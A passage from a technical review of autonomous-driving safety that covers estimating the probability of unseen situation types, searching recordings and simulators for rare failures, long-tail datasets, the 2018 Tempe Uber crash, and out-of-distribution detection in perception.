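The method bounds the probability of any single missing type, but not the total probability of many rarer ones. Suppose that 1 per cent of all situations come from 1,000 types with a probability of 0.00001 each. After 50,000 samples, engineers would have seen about 393 of these types. No missing type would have a probability as high as 0.0001, yet the 607 unseen types would together make up 0.6 per cent of all situations, or one in 165.

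Good–Turing estimation would show this, because about 303 types would have appeared exactly once, and 303/50,000 is 0.6 per cent. If the engineers entered all 393 rare types in the coupon model, the model would require far more samples but still wouldn't estimate the 0.6 per cent. Hauer and colleagues find it difficult to choose a suitable probability for the hypothetical type in advance.

### Variation within a type

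Seeing a type of situation once doesn't show how much it can vary. When another car cuts in ahead, for example, the danger depends on its speed and distance. *How Much Data is Enough?* (2017) proposed an early statistical method for deciding how much recorded driving is needed to model such variation, and applied it to how drivers follow the car ahead.

De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, measure completeness in a similar way. They describe each recorded activity, such as braking, by a few numbers and estimate how those numbers are distributed. They treat the data as more complete as the likely error of that estimate shrinks. Engineers can use this to decide whether another month of recording would teach them much about braking, but not whether it would capture an unanticipated object, such as a disco ball.

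A later measure connects the amount of data to risk. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, estimate the risk from one category of scenario as

risk = exposure × crash probability

Exposure is how often the category occurs per hour of driving, and the crash probability comes from simulations based on recorded examples. The estimate is uncertain because exposure varies from hour to hour, the recorded examples are only a sample, and the number of simulations is limited. To measure the error from having only a sample of examples, de Gelder and Op den Camp use bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a new set from the recorded examples, in which some appear more than once and others not at all, and see how much the crash probability changes.

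Suppose engineers record 400 cut-ins in 100 hours, or 4 per hour, and simulations give a crash probability of 0.0001 per cut-in, with a standard error of 30 per cent. If cut-ins occur independently, the standard error of their rate is √400/100 = 0.2 per hour, or 5 per cent. The estimated risk is 0.0004 crashes per hour. Independent relative errors combine roughly as √(5² + 30²), so the standard error of the risk is also about 30 per cent. Recording for longer just to count more cut-ins would barely reduce this error. The engineers need more varied examples or more simulations, depending on which shortage causes most of the 30 per cent.

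De Gelder and Op den Camp distinguish whether an assessment includes every relevant category from whether it includes enough variation within each one. Their measure covers only variation within categories, so a company could report a very precise risk estimate even if its list of categories omitted an important one.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses more than 200,000 motorway scenarios in 10 categories to measure how well recordings cover an operating domain, and how well the extracted scenarios cover the recordings. It leaves measuring completeness to future work. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that completeness was the least discussed of six kinds of scenario metric and had no agreed definition. The paper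 uses the word mainly to describe whether each scenario contains enough detail. A regulator who reads that a dataset is "complete" therefore needs to ask what the company means.

### How fast surprises arrive

Engineers can also track how often they are surprised. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman defines a surprise as a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the developers did not know about. An ordinary software bug does not count, since the developers knew what the software should do. If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur about as often after deployment.

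Counting surprises differs from counting disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. A driver may take over because of a known bug, so engineers have to examine each case and count only the surprises. They also have to look for surprises that did no harm, such as near misses. If a company starts investigating only crashes, its reported surprise rate could fall even though surprises are just as common.

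Extrapolating a falling rate of surprises is risky because different models can fit the same counts and predict very different futures. Suppose a fleet meets 64, 32, 16 and 8 surprises in four successive blocks of a million miles. If the number keeps halving, the expected number in the eighth block is 0.5. But the counts also fit a model in which a long tail of rare situations contributes a constant 4 surprises per block and only the rest halve. This model predicts 64, 34, 19 and 11.5 surprises for the first four blocks, well within random variation of the observed numbers, and 4.5 for the eighth, nine times as many as the first model predicts.

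Software engineers have used such extrapolations, known as reliability growth models, for decades. Zhao and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing that nobody can trust these models in advance, and that a model that is usually accurate for a system can occasionally be seriously wrong. The surprise rate is therefore better evidence about next month's rate than about its eventual level.

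### Types seen too few times

A developer usually needs more than one example of a type, because at the learning rate assumed earlier, software that has seen a single example recognises only 2 per cent of such objects. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore proposes estimating the total probability of all types with fewer than τ examples. Engineers choose τ to suit their system. If τ is 1, this total is the missing mass.

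The Good–Turing method also estimates the total probability of types that have appeared exactly once, at about 2*f*₂/*n*. In the example with 12 types seen once and 6 seen twice, this is 0.00024. Adding the 0.00024 for unseen types gives about 0.00048, so about one situation in 2,100 belongs to a type with fewer than two examples.

Pal and colleagues tested the proposal on wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on driving. The wearable data were 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, such as walking and falling, and 1,533 recordings of two people from a public dataset. The hospital data covered 275 admissions, sorted by diagnosis. After they divided the activities finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, types with fewer than five examples accounted for about 95 per cent of the probability in the first wearable dataset. The share was about the same in the hospital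 data.

Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the problem is general, but it is weak evidence because the percentage depends on how finely they divided the data. A coarser division would have given a lower figure. They also set each type's probability equal to its share of the recordings instead of using the Good–Turing estimate. Types that never appeared therefore get a probability of zero, so the missing mass is always zero, and the figure of 0.00048 above would be only 0.00024. A threshold suits driving well, but these tests don't show how well it would work there.

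### Samples that are not independent

The formulas above assume independent samples, but a car's successive situations share the same street, weather and traffic. If 50,000 situations come from 500 trips of 100 situations each, and the correlation within a trip is 0.1, they contain as much information as about

50,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 4,600

independent ones. If none of them shows a certain event, the upper bound on its rate is then one in 1,500, not one in 17,000.

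Repeated sightings at a single event can also make a rare type look common. If a car drives past a carnival and records 40 floats, the type "carnival float" does not count towards *f*₁, although the fleet has passed only one carnival. Engineers can avoid this by counting the days on which each type appears. Suppose a fleet has recorded for 1,000 days, and 30 types appeared on only one day each. The expected number of new types on the next day is then about 30/1,000, or about one new type every 33 days.

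The sample must also come from the roads the claim is about. Hauer and colleagues note that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the types found in the mountains. An estimate from even a billion miles on dry streets in Phoenix gives no information about types that occur only in snow.

### A world that keeps changing

Past data also gives no information about things that did not exist when it was collected. The day before e-scooters first arrived in a city, a fleet there could have had a missing mass close to zero. Zhao and colleagues list changes in the distribution of situations, for example because of new roads and roadworks, as an unsolved practical problem. In Koopman's scheme, a rising surprise rate can mean either that the system has become worse at handling unknowns or that the world has changed.

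The missing mass depends on the road and the list of types, so old recordings remain useful after a software update. But a bound on the system's failure rate applies strictly only to the software version that was driving. If a company updates its software every week, and its 1,000 cars each drive 200 km a day, each version covers 1.4 million km. Even with no failures, the company could only conclude from the rule of three that the version fails less than once per 467,000 km.

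Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a useful approximation if a simple safety subsystem catches most errors and stays the same, because the overall rate may then change little even when the machine learning changes. This argument is less convincing for perception, because a subsystem that relies on the same sensors can miss the same objects.

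### Merging and splitting types

None of the estimates is meaningful until engineers have decided what counts as one type. Suppose that 8 of the 12 types seen once are objects lying on the road, such as a sofa, a ladder and a mattress. One team merges these with the common type "debris". Another team keeps them separate but also splits "pedestrian" by clothing and lighting, which creates 50 more types with one example each. The numbers of types seen twice change too:

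| Sorting | Seen once | Seen twice | One new type per | Missing types, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 12 | 6 | 4,200 situations | 12 |
| **Road objects merged** | 4 | 3 | 12,500 situations | 3 |
| **Pedestrians split** | 62 | 31 | 800 situations | 62 |

All three rows describe the same 50,000 recordings, but the missing mass differs by a factor of 15. Each figure is correct for its own list. Pal and colleagues saw the same effect when they split their public dataset into 14, then 44, then 78 types. The share of probability in types with too few examples rose each time.

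Merging categories makes the missing mass look smaller, but broad categories give weaker tests. The best division groups situations that the system perceives equally well, so it depends on the system. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues give the example of a system whose response depends on the colour of the vehicle ahead. A description of the scenario must include the colour for that system, but the colour is irrelevant to others.

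Companies could therefore choose a division that makes their results look better. To prevent this, they can set the definitions before they start counting, and they can report the estimate at several levels of detail. A regulator who wants to compare two companies needs both sets of recordings to be sorted by the same rules.

### Events that never reached the sample

The estimates cover only situations that can reach the collection. Debris that the sensors never register, or that never triggers a recording, is not counted in *f*₁. Sampling all driving at random removes the bias introduced by the triggers, but it still misses objects that the sensors don't register or that reviewers overlook.

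Sorting errors affect this estimate more than they affect most statistics. If labellers wrongly put 10 of the 50,000 recordings each in a type of its own, *f*₁ rises from 12 to 22 and the estimated missing mass nearly doubles. If they instead file unfamiliar objects under "debris", *f*₁ falls. Because the estimate depends on so few recordings, engineers can have several people check each one.

### Sampling by place and season

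Engineers can reduce the problem of unrepresentative samples by making a separate estimate for each place and season, and weighting each by its share of the driving. Suppose that 45,000 of the 50,000 situations come from summer and 5,000 from winter, but that winter will make up a quarter of future driving. Of the 12 types seen once, 3 occur only in summer and 9 only in winter. The missing mass is then 3/45,000, or 0.00007, in summer and 9/5,000, or 0.0018, in winter. Weighted by future driving, it comes to

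0.75 × 0.00007 + 0.25 × 0.0018 ≈ 0.0005

This is twice the estimate from the pooled data. It also suggests that engineers should collect more data in winter, when a situation is 27 times as likely to be of a new type as in summer. The method can correct only for differences that someone thought to use in grouping the data. Each group also needs enough data, and a fleet that operates in 20 cities has 80 groups if its data are split by city and season.

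### Estimating again after release

Because roads change, engineers can repeat the estimate regularly, for example by checking 50,000 new random situations each month against the list as it stood at the start of that month. If 12 do not fit, the missing mass of that list is about 0.00024. If the number rises to 30 the next month, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the engineers should look for something new on the roads.

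ISO 21448 already requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that some data, such as the system's emergency reactions and unexpected driver takeovers, can come only from customers' vehicles. Koopman and Wagner consider both field monitoring and repeated improvement during development essential for practical safety. The disadvantage of field monitoring is that the company discovers new types of situations while the public is already sharing the road with its cars.

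### Conservative Bayesian bounds

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers learned before the road test, including from simulations and design checks. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge by assigning a starting probability to every possible failure rate and updating these probabilities with the test results. But few engineers could justify such detailed starting probabilities, and when the test produces few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on them.

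Zhao, Salako and colleagues require much less. Engineers state only how confident they are, before road testing, that the system has reached a certain goal. The method then considers every starting distribution that agrees with this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and the engineers want to claim a rate of at most *p*, then after *n* miles without a failure their confidence in that claim is at least

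θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In the least favourable case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and a system that misses it has a failure rate barely above *p*, which gives it the best possible chance of passing the test.

Suppose the goal is to be 100 times as safe as human drivers, and the claim is only that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The formula gives these distances without a fatality for 95 per cent confidence:

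| Confidence in the goal before road tests | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| **10 per cent** | 476 million |
| **50 per cent** | 273 million |
| **90 per cent** | 69 million |
| **95 per cent** | none |

Strong evidence from before the test can reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles by three-quarters, while weak evidence makes the requirement stricter. The danger, shown in the last row, is that a company already 95 per cent confident does not need to drive at all. Strigini wrote in the mailing-list exchange that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence engineers can have before it.

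That earlier 90 per cent confidence is hardest to justify for unanticipated situations, because design checks and simulations mostly cover situations that somebody has listed and cannot support it for the rest. If the missing mass is so small that the system would meet the target even if it failed in every unlisted type of situation, the engineers need evidence only about the listed types. With a missing mass of 0.00024 per situation and ten situations per kilometre, a car meets an unlisted type about every 420 km, which is far too often for this argument to work yet for fatalities.

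## Searching recordings and simulations for unanticipated situations

The missing mass shows how often a fleet meets situations of unlisted types, but engineers have to find recordings of those situations before they can fix anything. A search works better the more it favours suspicious cases, so its results aren't the random sample needed to estimate a rate. If a search returns 100 missed pedestrians, engineers can study those failures but can't tell from them how often the system misses a pedestrian.

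Searches for rare things also return many false hits. Suppose an archive holds 10 million clips of 20 seconds each, and 10 of them show a loose horse. A program that detects 90 per cent of the horses and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other clips returns 9 clips of horses and about 10,000 false hits. Watching all the returned clips takes about 56 hours, compared with about 55,600 hours for the whole archive.

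### Disagreement between models or sensors

Engineers can run two detectors on the same recordings and keep the clips in which only one of them reports an object. The second detector can be much larger than the car's own, because it runs in a data centre after the drive. The two detectors can also use different sensors. If the lidar detector finds a pedestrian and the camera detector doesn't, a person checks the clip. Unlike the usual form of shadow mode, these comparisons don't depend on how a driver reacted.

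Comparing the two detectors exposes only the mistakes they don't share. Suppose each misses 2 per cent of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, the second detector finds 98 per cent of the pedestrians the first missed. If developers trained both on the same data, the second might also miss 80 per cent of those pedestrians, and the comparison would expose only a fifth of the first detector's failures. Engineers can't measure this overlap from the disagreements, because the detectors agree when both miss a pedestrian.

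Models with different training are therefore more useful for this purpose. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, with versions trained further on driving data. One driving model, RecogDrive, missed kerbs and rocks that its general-purpose base model had recognised, and planned unsafe paths as a result.

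A disagreement also doesn't show which side is right. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested ten models that describe what they will do before they output a path. Depending on the model, the description and the path disagreed in 50 to 97 per cent of scenarios. Computing a new path from the description improved the average score for eight of the ten models but lowered it for the two best planners, both versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. A search based on such disagreements would return at least half of these recordings, and people would still have to judge each one. The rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, where there is less to disagree about.

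### Labels from hindsight

A program that searches a recording can use later frames, which the live system did not yet have, to label objects in earlier ones. The debris from the camera example fills fewer than 4 rows of pixels at 100 m but 18 rows at 20 m. The program can detect the debris at 20 m, use the car's recorded motion to calculate where the debris appears in earlier frames, and label it there. At 30 m/s, the car covers those 80 m in 2.7 seconds, so a 10 Hz recording provides about 27 earlier labeled frames. The program then lists the frames in which the live detector missed the debris.

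Nobody has to draw boxes by hand, or name the object if the program looks for anything solid. But the object must be clearly visible at some point in the recording. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and back again, the recording may contain no better view. If another car knocks debris aside, the earlier positions calculated for the debris will be wrong.

*nuReasoning* uses hindsight in two ways. An offline program combined lidar scans from many frames to locate objects, and a language model was given the car's later path to explain the decision behind it. Experts checked the explanations, but the paper acknowledges that hindsight effects can remain. For instance, a model given a path in which the car braked may attribute the braking to a pedestrian whom the driver never noticed.

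### Clusters and text queries

Clustering can find groups of similar situations before anyone has named them. A network summarizes each clip as a set of numbers, called an embedding, and clustering groups the clips whose embeddings are close. If it sorts a million clips into 1,000 groups, an engineer can watch five clips from each group in 28 hours.

When all the clips are clustered, many of the groups will reflect the weather or the city, and a very rare object may not have enough clips to form a group. Clustering only the known failures works better. For example, if 60 of 1,000 missed pedestrians form a group, an engineer can notice that all 60 are wearing yellow without having suspected clothing in advance. But clustering, like a novelty score, can't separate things that the network represents identically.

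Engineers who already know what they are looking for can search recordings by describing it in words. *SMc2f* (2026) explains that companies need this because sorting through petabytes of driving data by hand takes too long and costs too much. The paper uses a public challenge with 1,000 recordings of 15 seconds each, about four hours in total. In the challenge, a program must find the recordings, moments and road users that match each description.

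In one common approach, a language model translates a description of a situation into a short program built from prewritten functions, such as a test of whether one road user is near another. The program runs on tracks that perception software has already extracted. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) says that these tracks contain missing detections and that hand-written functions are hard to extend to every visual concept. Its system therefore adds functions that ask a vision-language model about the images. It also runs each program on real recordings and uses the output to correct errors.

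Finding a horse that the tracker missed requires searching the images rather than only the tracks, and someone has to think to search for horses. Engineers could instead use a model to find anything unusual. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) used a language model to give each scene a rarity score and prioritized high-scoring scenes when sampling training data. The result depends on which scenes the model scores as rare. An articulated bus looks ordinary to most people, and most models would probably score it as ordinary too, so a rarity score might not have singled out the bus that the robotaxi hit.

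### Searching a simulator for failures

In a simulator, engineers can create situations instead of waiting for them. They choose which settings to vary, such as the height of the sun or the position of a pedestrian, and define a score for how close the system came to failing. A search program runs a few tests, compares the scores and picks new settings that look more likely to cause a failure.

In the earlier example, glare blinds a camera only when the sun is between 7 and 9 degrees above the horizon. If the program picks sun heights at random between 0 and 90 degrees, it hits this range about once in 45 tests. If the detector's confidence already drops a little at 15 degrees and more at 11, the program can follow that trend and reach the failure much sooner. It can't do this if confidence stays the same until 9 degrees.

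Engineers can also spread the tests evenly. If they run one test in each of 100 equal steps across the 90 degrees, at least one test always falls within the range. A method called Latin hypercube sampling does this for several settings at once, without needing more tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the tests cover every combination of settings. If the failure also requires the pedestrian to be within an equally narrow range of positions, only about one test in 2,000 meets both conditions, so 100 tests would probably miss it.

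Other road users in a simulator usually follow recordings or simple rules. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to control some of them instead. Each of these pedestrians or drivers has a written role, and every two seconds the model selects their next action. The researchers built more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types. The best of eight planners scored 0.651 out of 1 on the scenarios designed to provoke collisions.

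People wrote the roles and placed the characters by hand. A character can still act in ways they did not anticipate, but only by combining actions the simulator offers, such as picking up an object or getting into a car. In the collision tests, the planners also receive the positions of other road users directly instead of interpreting camera images, so the tests can reveal bad decisions but not perception failures.

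### What long-tail datasets count as rare

Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 came from such searches. In a trial, Xu and colleagues applied their selection rules to 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving. The rules use automatic labels to find events such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. The rules selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that. The dataset's claim that its situations occur in less than 0.03 per cent of driving comes from this result. The figure measures how often events matched a rule and passed human review, so it leaves out anything the automatic labels missed. The researchers also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular objects.

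Xu and colleagues score a driving model on this dataset by comparing its path with three paths that experts have rated from 0 to 10. A path close to a rated one gets that rating, and no path gets less than 4. The entries they describe scored between 7.54 and 7.99. In a separate internal test, training on the dataset raised a simple model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22.

Wagner and colleagues recorded the 1,000 nine-second scenarios in their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, over two years in south-west Germany. They picked some by hand, such as accidents and road closures, and included construction zones and bad weather. They chose the rest by comparison with an older dataset, nuScenes, treating its most common categories, up to about 80 per cent of its data, as ordinary. Night driving counts as rare because about 88 per cent of nuScenes scenes take place by day, and overtaking at more than 100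 km/h counts as rare because nuScenes has no speeds above about 60 km/h. Both are routine on a German motorway, so the rule identifies situations that are scarce or missing in nuScenes, which is useful for testing models trained on it.

The best model, Alpamayo 2, scored 5.06 out of 10, and the older end-to-end model UniAD scored 3.29. A safe path that ignores the navigation instruction scores 4. Wagner and colleagues argue that decisions in rare situations, rather than perception, have long been the main limit on self-driving. Their results give this some support, since a model that correctly describes a closed lane and then plans a path into it must have detected the closure. But the dataset mostly contains conditions that people can easily name, so it is a weak test of perception in unanticipated situations.

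For *nuReasoning*, Gemini rated 30-second clips from the front camera of Motional's cars for difficulty on a scale of 1 to 10. Experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72 per cent of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds. An unusual object qualifies only if it makes the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. This rule excludes harmless objects, but it also excludes failures in which the car should have reacted and didn't, such as driving over a plank without slowing down.

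In tests on *nuReasoning*, adding the explanations and other reasoning labels to the training data raised a planner's score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100 and reduced the average error in its planned path from 1.94 to 1.56 m. Every version of the planner trained on the same clips, so the gain came from the labels, and the tests don't measure how much the choice of rare clips helped.

Mao and colleagues use a formula for rarity. If *n* of *N* images contain an element such as "geese", its score is approximately

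log(*N*/*n*)

In a set of 200,000 images, an element that appears in 20 scores 9.2 and one that appears in half scores 0.7 (using natural logarithms). An image's score is the sum of its elements' scores, adjusted so that an image with many common objects doesn't look rare. Reviewers checked the 2,500 or so highest-scoring images and kept 1,000. The elements come from written descriptions of the images, so an object left out of the descriptions adds nothing to the score. "Police officer" is among the rarest terms, which probably reflects what the descriptions include as well as how often police officers are on the road.

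The table applies the four rules to some invented cases.

| Situation | Xu and colleagues | Wagner and colleagues | *nuReasoning* | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loose horse, and the car brakes** | Selected | Only if someone picks it by hand | Selected | Selected if the description names it |
| **Parked carnival float, and the car drives on** | Only if someone searches for floats | Only if someone picks it by hand | Left out | Selected if the description names it |
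| **Empty street at night** | Left out | Selected | Left out | Left out |
| **Strip of tyre that no person or program notices** | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

A high score on one of these datasets therefore shows only that a model handles situations that are rare by one definition. The last row is the most worrying for perception because all four rules exclude it.

### Whether generated data helps

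Once a search has found a rare case, developers can generate more examples of it. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary dashcam videos of rare events and generated the side views that a driving model needs. They trained Alpamayo-R1 further on such clips and tested it in a closed-loop simulation, where the model's steering determines which images it receives next. Its average score rose from 0.534 to 0.748, and its collision rate fell from 58.8 per cent to zero.

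Most of this improvement probably came from the extra training itself. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen clips alone apparently raised the score to 0.716 and reduced collisions to 11.1 per cent. Adding the generated clips raised the score by another 0.032, while adding real recordings from all the cameras raised it by 0.048. The test used 53 events, but the collision rates match counts out of 17 or 18. If the rates were calculated from that few events, the difference between 11.1 per cent and zero is only two crashes, which could easily be chance.

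More generated data did not always help. When Liu and colleagues added clips based on Waymo's videos, the score for uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. They attribute the fall to the Waymo data having too few intersections with traffic cones or people directing traffic.

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of generated data improving perception. They used a handful of real clips to adapt a video generator to lorries carrying trees, then added 500 generated clips to the 50,000 real ones used to train a detector. The share of these lorries that the detector found (its recall) rose from 1.0 to 69.7 per cent. Its average precision on the regular test set hardly changed, going from 66.7 to 66.8 per cent.

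This is a large gain on one type of object that somebody had already identified. If such lorries appear in one situation in a million, the improvement prevents about 0.7 failures per million situations, while the earlier estimate of the missing mass puts 240 situations per million in unlisted types. Generating data is a good way to repair known gaps, but developers need other methods to find unknown ones.

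### Failures that nobody had specified

A query needs words, a simulator contains only what its developers built or trained it to contain, and two similar models can miss the same object. A search can still find situations that engineers didn't have in mind, because they have to specify how to recognise that something has gone wrong, but not always what caused it.

In 2018, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, by adding stray points to recorded lidar scans. The points were outside the area in which the software looked for obstacles, so they should have made no difference. But when 10 points were added to scans of more than 100,000 points, Apollo reported fewer obstacles in 27 of 1,000 scans. With 1,000 extra points, it did so in 335. Nobody had listed stray points outside that area as something that could make the software miss a car.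 Apollo has changed since then, so these rates are out of date, but the method needs no labels and can be repeated on any new version.

Looking for disagreement between models has led to similar discoveries. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues presented DeepXplore, a program that alters an image until networks trained for the same task give different answers. They applied it to three similar networks that steered a car. Slightly darkening one image made a network steer right, into a guard rail, instead of left. The researchers had chosen to vary the brightness, but did not specify the road, the guard rail or the degree of darkness in advance. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the search took longer when the networks were more alike, which is evidence that disagreement is less useful between similarly trained models.

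More recently, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, turned dashcam videos from 17 American cities into 4,244 simulated work zones. They tested planners on the 2,201 in which a replay of the original drive scored above 90 out of 100. The best planner, a version of Pluto that combines learning with rules, scored 57.5. It left the lanes that the human driver had used in 17.8 per cent of the tests. This fell to 1.2 per cent when Ghosh and colleagues counted every mapped lane as permitted, so in most of these cases the planner had stayed on the normal road when the work zone required a different lane.

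The likely cause is that Pluto takes lane centre lines as an input, which helps in normal traffic but seems to draw the planner into closed lanes. Ghosh and colleagues chose to study work zones but did not set out to find a fault in that input. The replay check may have removed some of the strangest scenes, because the simulator can give a low score to a correct reconstruction of unusual driving.

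All three searches needed a check that could fail, such as comparing two answers that should match. Wet concrete could pass every such check. Two detectors might both classify it as road, and small changes to the image may not alter their answers. A text query would find wet concrete only if someone thought to search for it. Otherwise, engineers would probably learn about the recording only after the car got stuck.

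## Recognising the unfamiliar while driving

A moving car has a second or two to detect that an input is unfamiliar and respond safely to a situation nobody planned for. Its software can't look at later frames or spend days on a strange clip, as engineers searching an archive can.

### The Tempe crash

A classifier with fixed classes computes a number *z*ₖ, called a logit, for each class *k*. It then turns the logits into probabilities:

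*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The classifier's probabilities for its known classes always add up to 1, even when the object in front of the car belongs to none of them. If "vehicle", "bicycle" and "pedestrian" have logits of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, their probabilities are 49, 40 and 11 per cent, and the label is "vehicle". If the "vehicle" logit drops to 1.7 in the next frame and the others stay the same, the label becomes "bicycle". Adding an "other" class helps only if the new object resembles that class's training examples.

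A person pushing a bicycle has features of several classes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had labelled her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
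| **5.6** | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| **5.2** | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Standing still |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Standing still |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| **1.5** | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
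| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Three design choices turned wrong labels into wrong predictions. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it could no longer detect that the woman was moving. The software also gave each class a typical goal. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes, but gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

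The sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). With the reaction time and braking used in earlier examples, it needed about 43 m to stop. Predicting her path by extending a straight line through her recorded positions, without any label, might have been enough to prevent the crash.

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, braking at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the crash, so by design the software only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have reduced this to about 18 mph, if the brakes could have reached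 that deceleration instantly.

The safety operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road.

The situation was familiar to Uber. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered such pedestrians. The gap was in the software, which Uber later changed to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through a newer version, which recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version included other changes, so the result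 doesn't show how much keeping the history alone would have helped.

### Scores for unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag an input that is unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't have to rely on a wrong label. The simplest score is

1 − max *p*ₖ

which is high when no class has a high probability. Its weakness is that the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 2 and 2 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, −8 and −8, with more than 99.9 per cent for the first class in both cases. The first object strongly resembles a vehicle, while the second matches "vehicle" only less badly than the others. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe an alternative called the energy score:

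−log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

This gives −12 for the first object and −2 for the second, and a higher score means less familiar.

Engineers can also train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. A common measure takes the entropy of the networks' average prediction, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one network gives 99 per cent to "vehicle" and another gives 99 per cent to "road", the result is 0.64. If both give 50 per cent to each, the result is zero, because their predictions match even though both are uncertain. Five networks need roughly five times the computation of one, which is a serious burden in a car. A less demanding method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off, but this also takes time.

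In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) compared two models that had learned the same task in different ways. Disagreements between them revealed systematic failures, most often in scenes that seemed normal. A detector that flags only strange scenes would probably miss these failures.

A third group of methods measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. For a class with average features *μ* and covariance Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an input with features *x* is

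*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

The covariance accounts for how much the features normally vary. A deviation of 3 in a feature that usually varies by 1 counts as much as a deviation of 30 in one that varies by 10.

*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the PixOOD method for use in vehicles. PixOOD divides an image into small patches and stores 1,000 typical feature patterns for each class. For every patch, it computes the distance to the nearest pattern and the logit of each class, then checks how common that pair of numbers was in training. It flags the patch if no class fits it well. PixOOD doesn't need examples of anomalies, but it can flag only differences that its features capture.

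Reconstruction methods have a network recreate the image from what it has recognised, and use the difference between the original and the copy as the anomaly score. If the network has labelled an armchair as road, it draws road there, so the armchair stands out in the comparison. De Martino and colleagues note that complex or repetitive textures also reconstruct badly and cause false alarms. Bogdoll used a related approach with a world model, a network that learns without labels what normal camera and lidar data look like.

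### Open vocabularies and filled space

An open-vocabulary detector uses a network trained on captioned images to convert both pictures and words into lists of numbers and compare them. Its list of classes isn't fixed, so an engineer can add "armchair" without training a new class. As with text searches of recordings, someone still has to supply the word, unless the detector looks for regions that match none of the words for normal road scenes.

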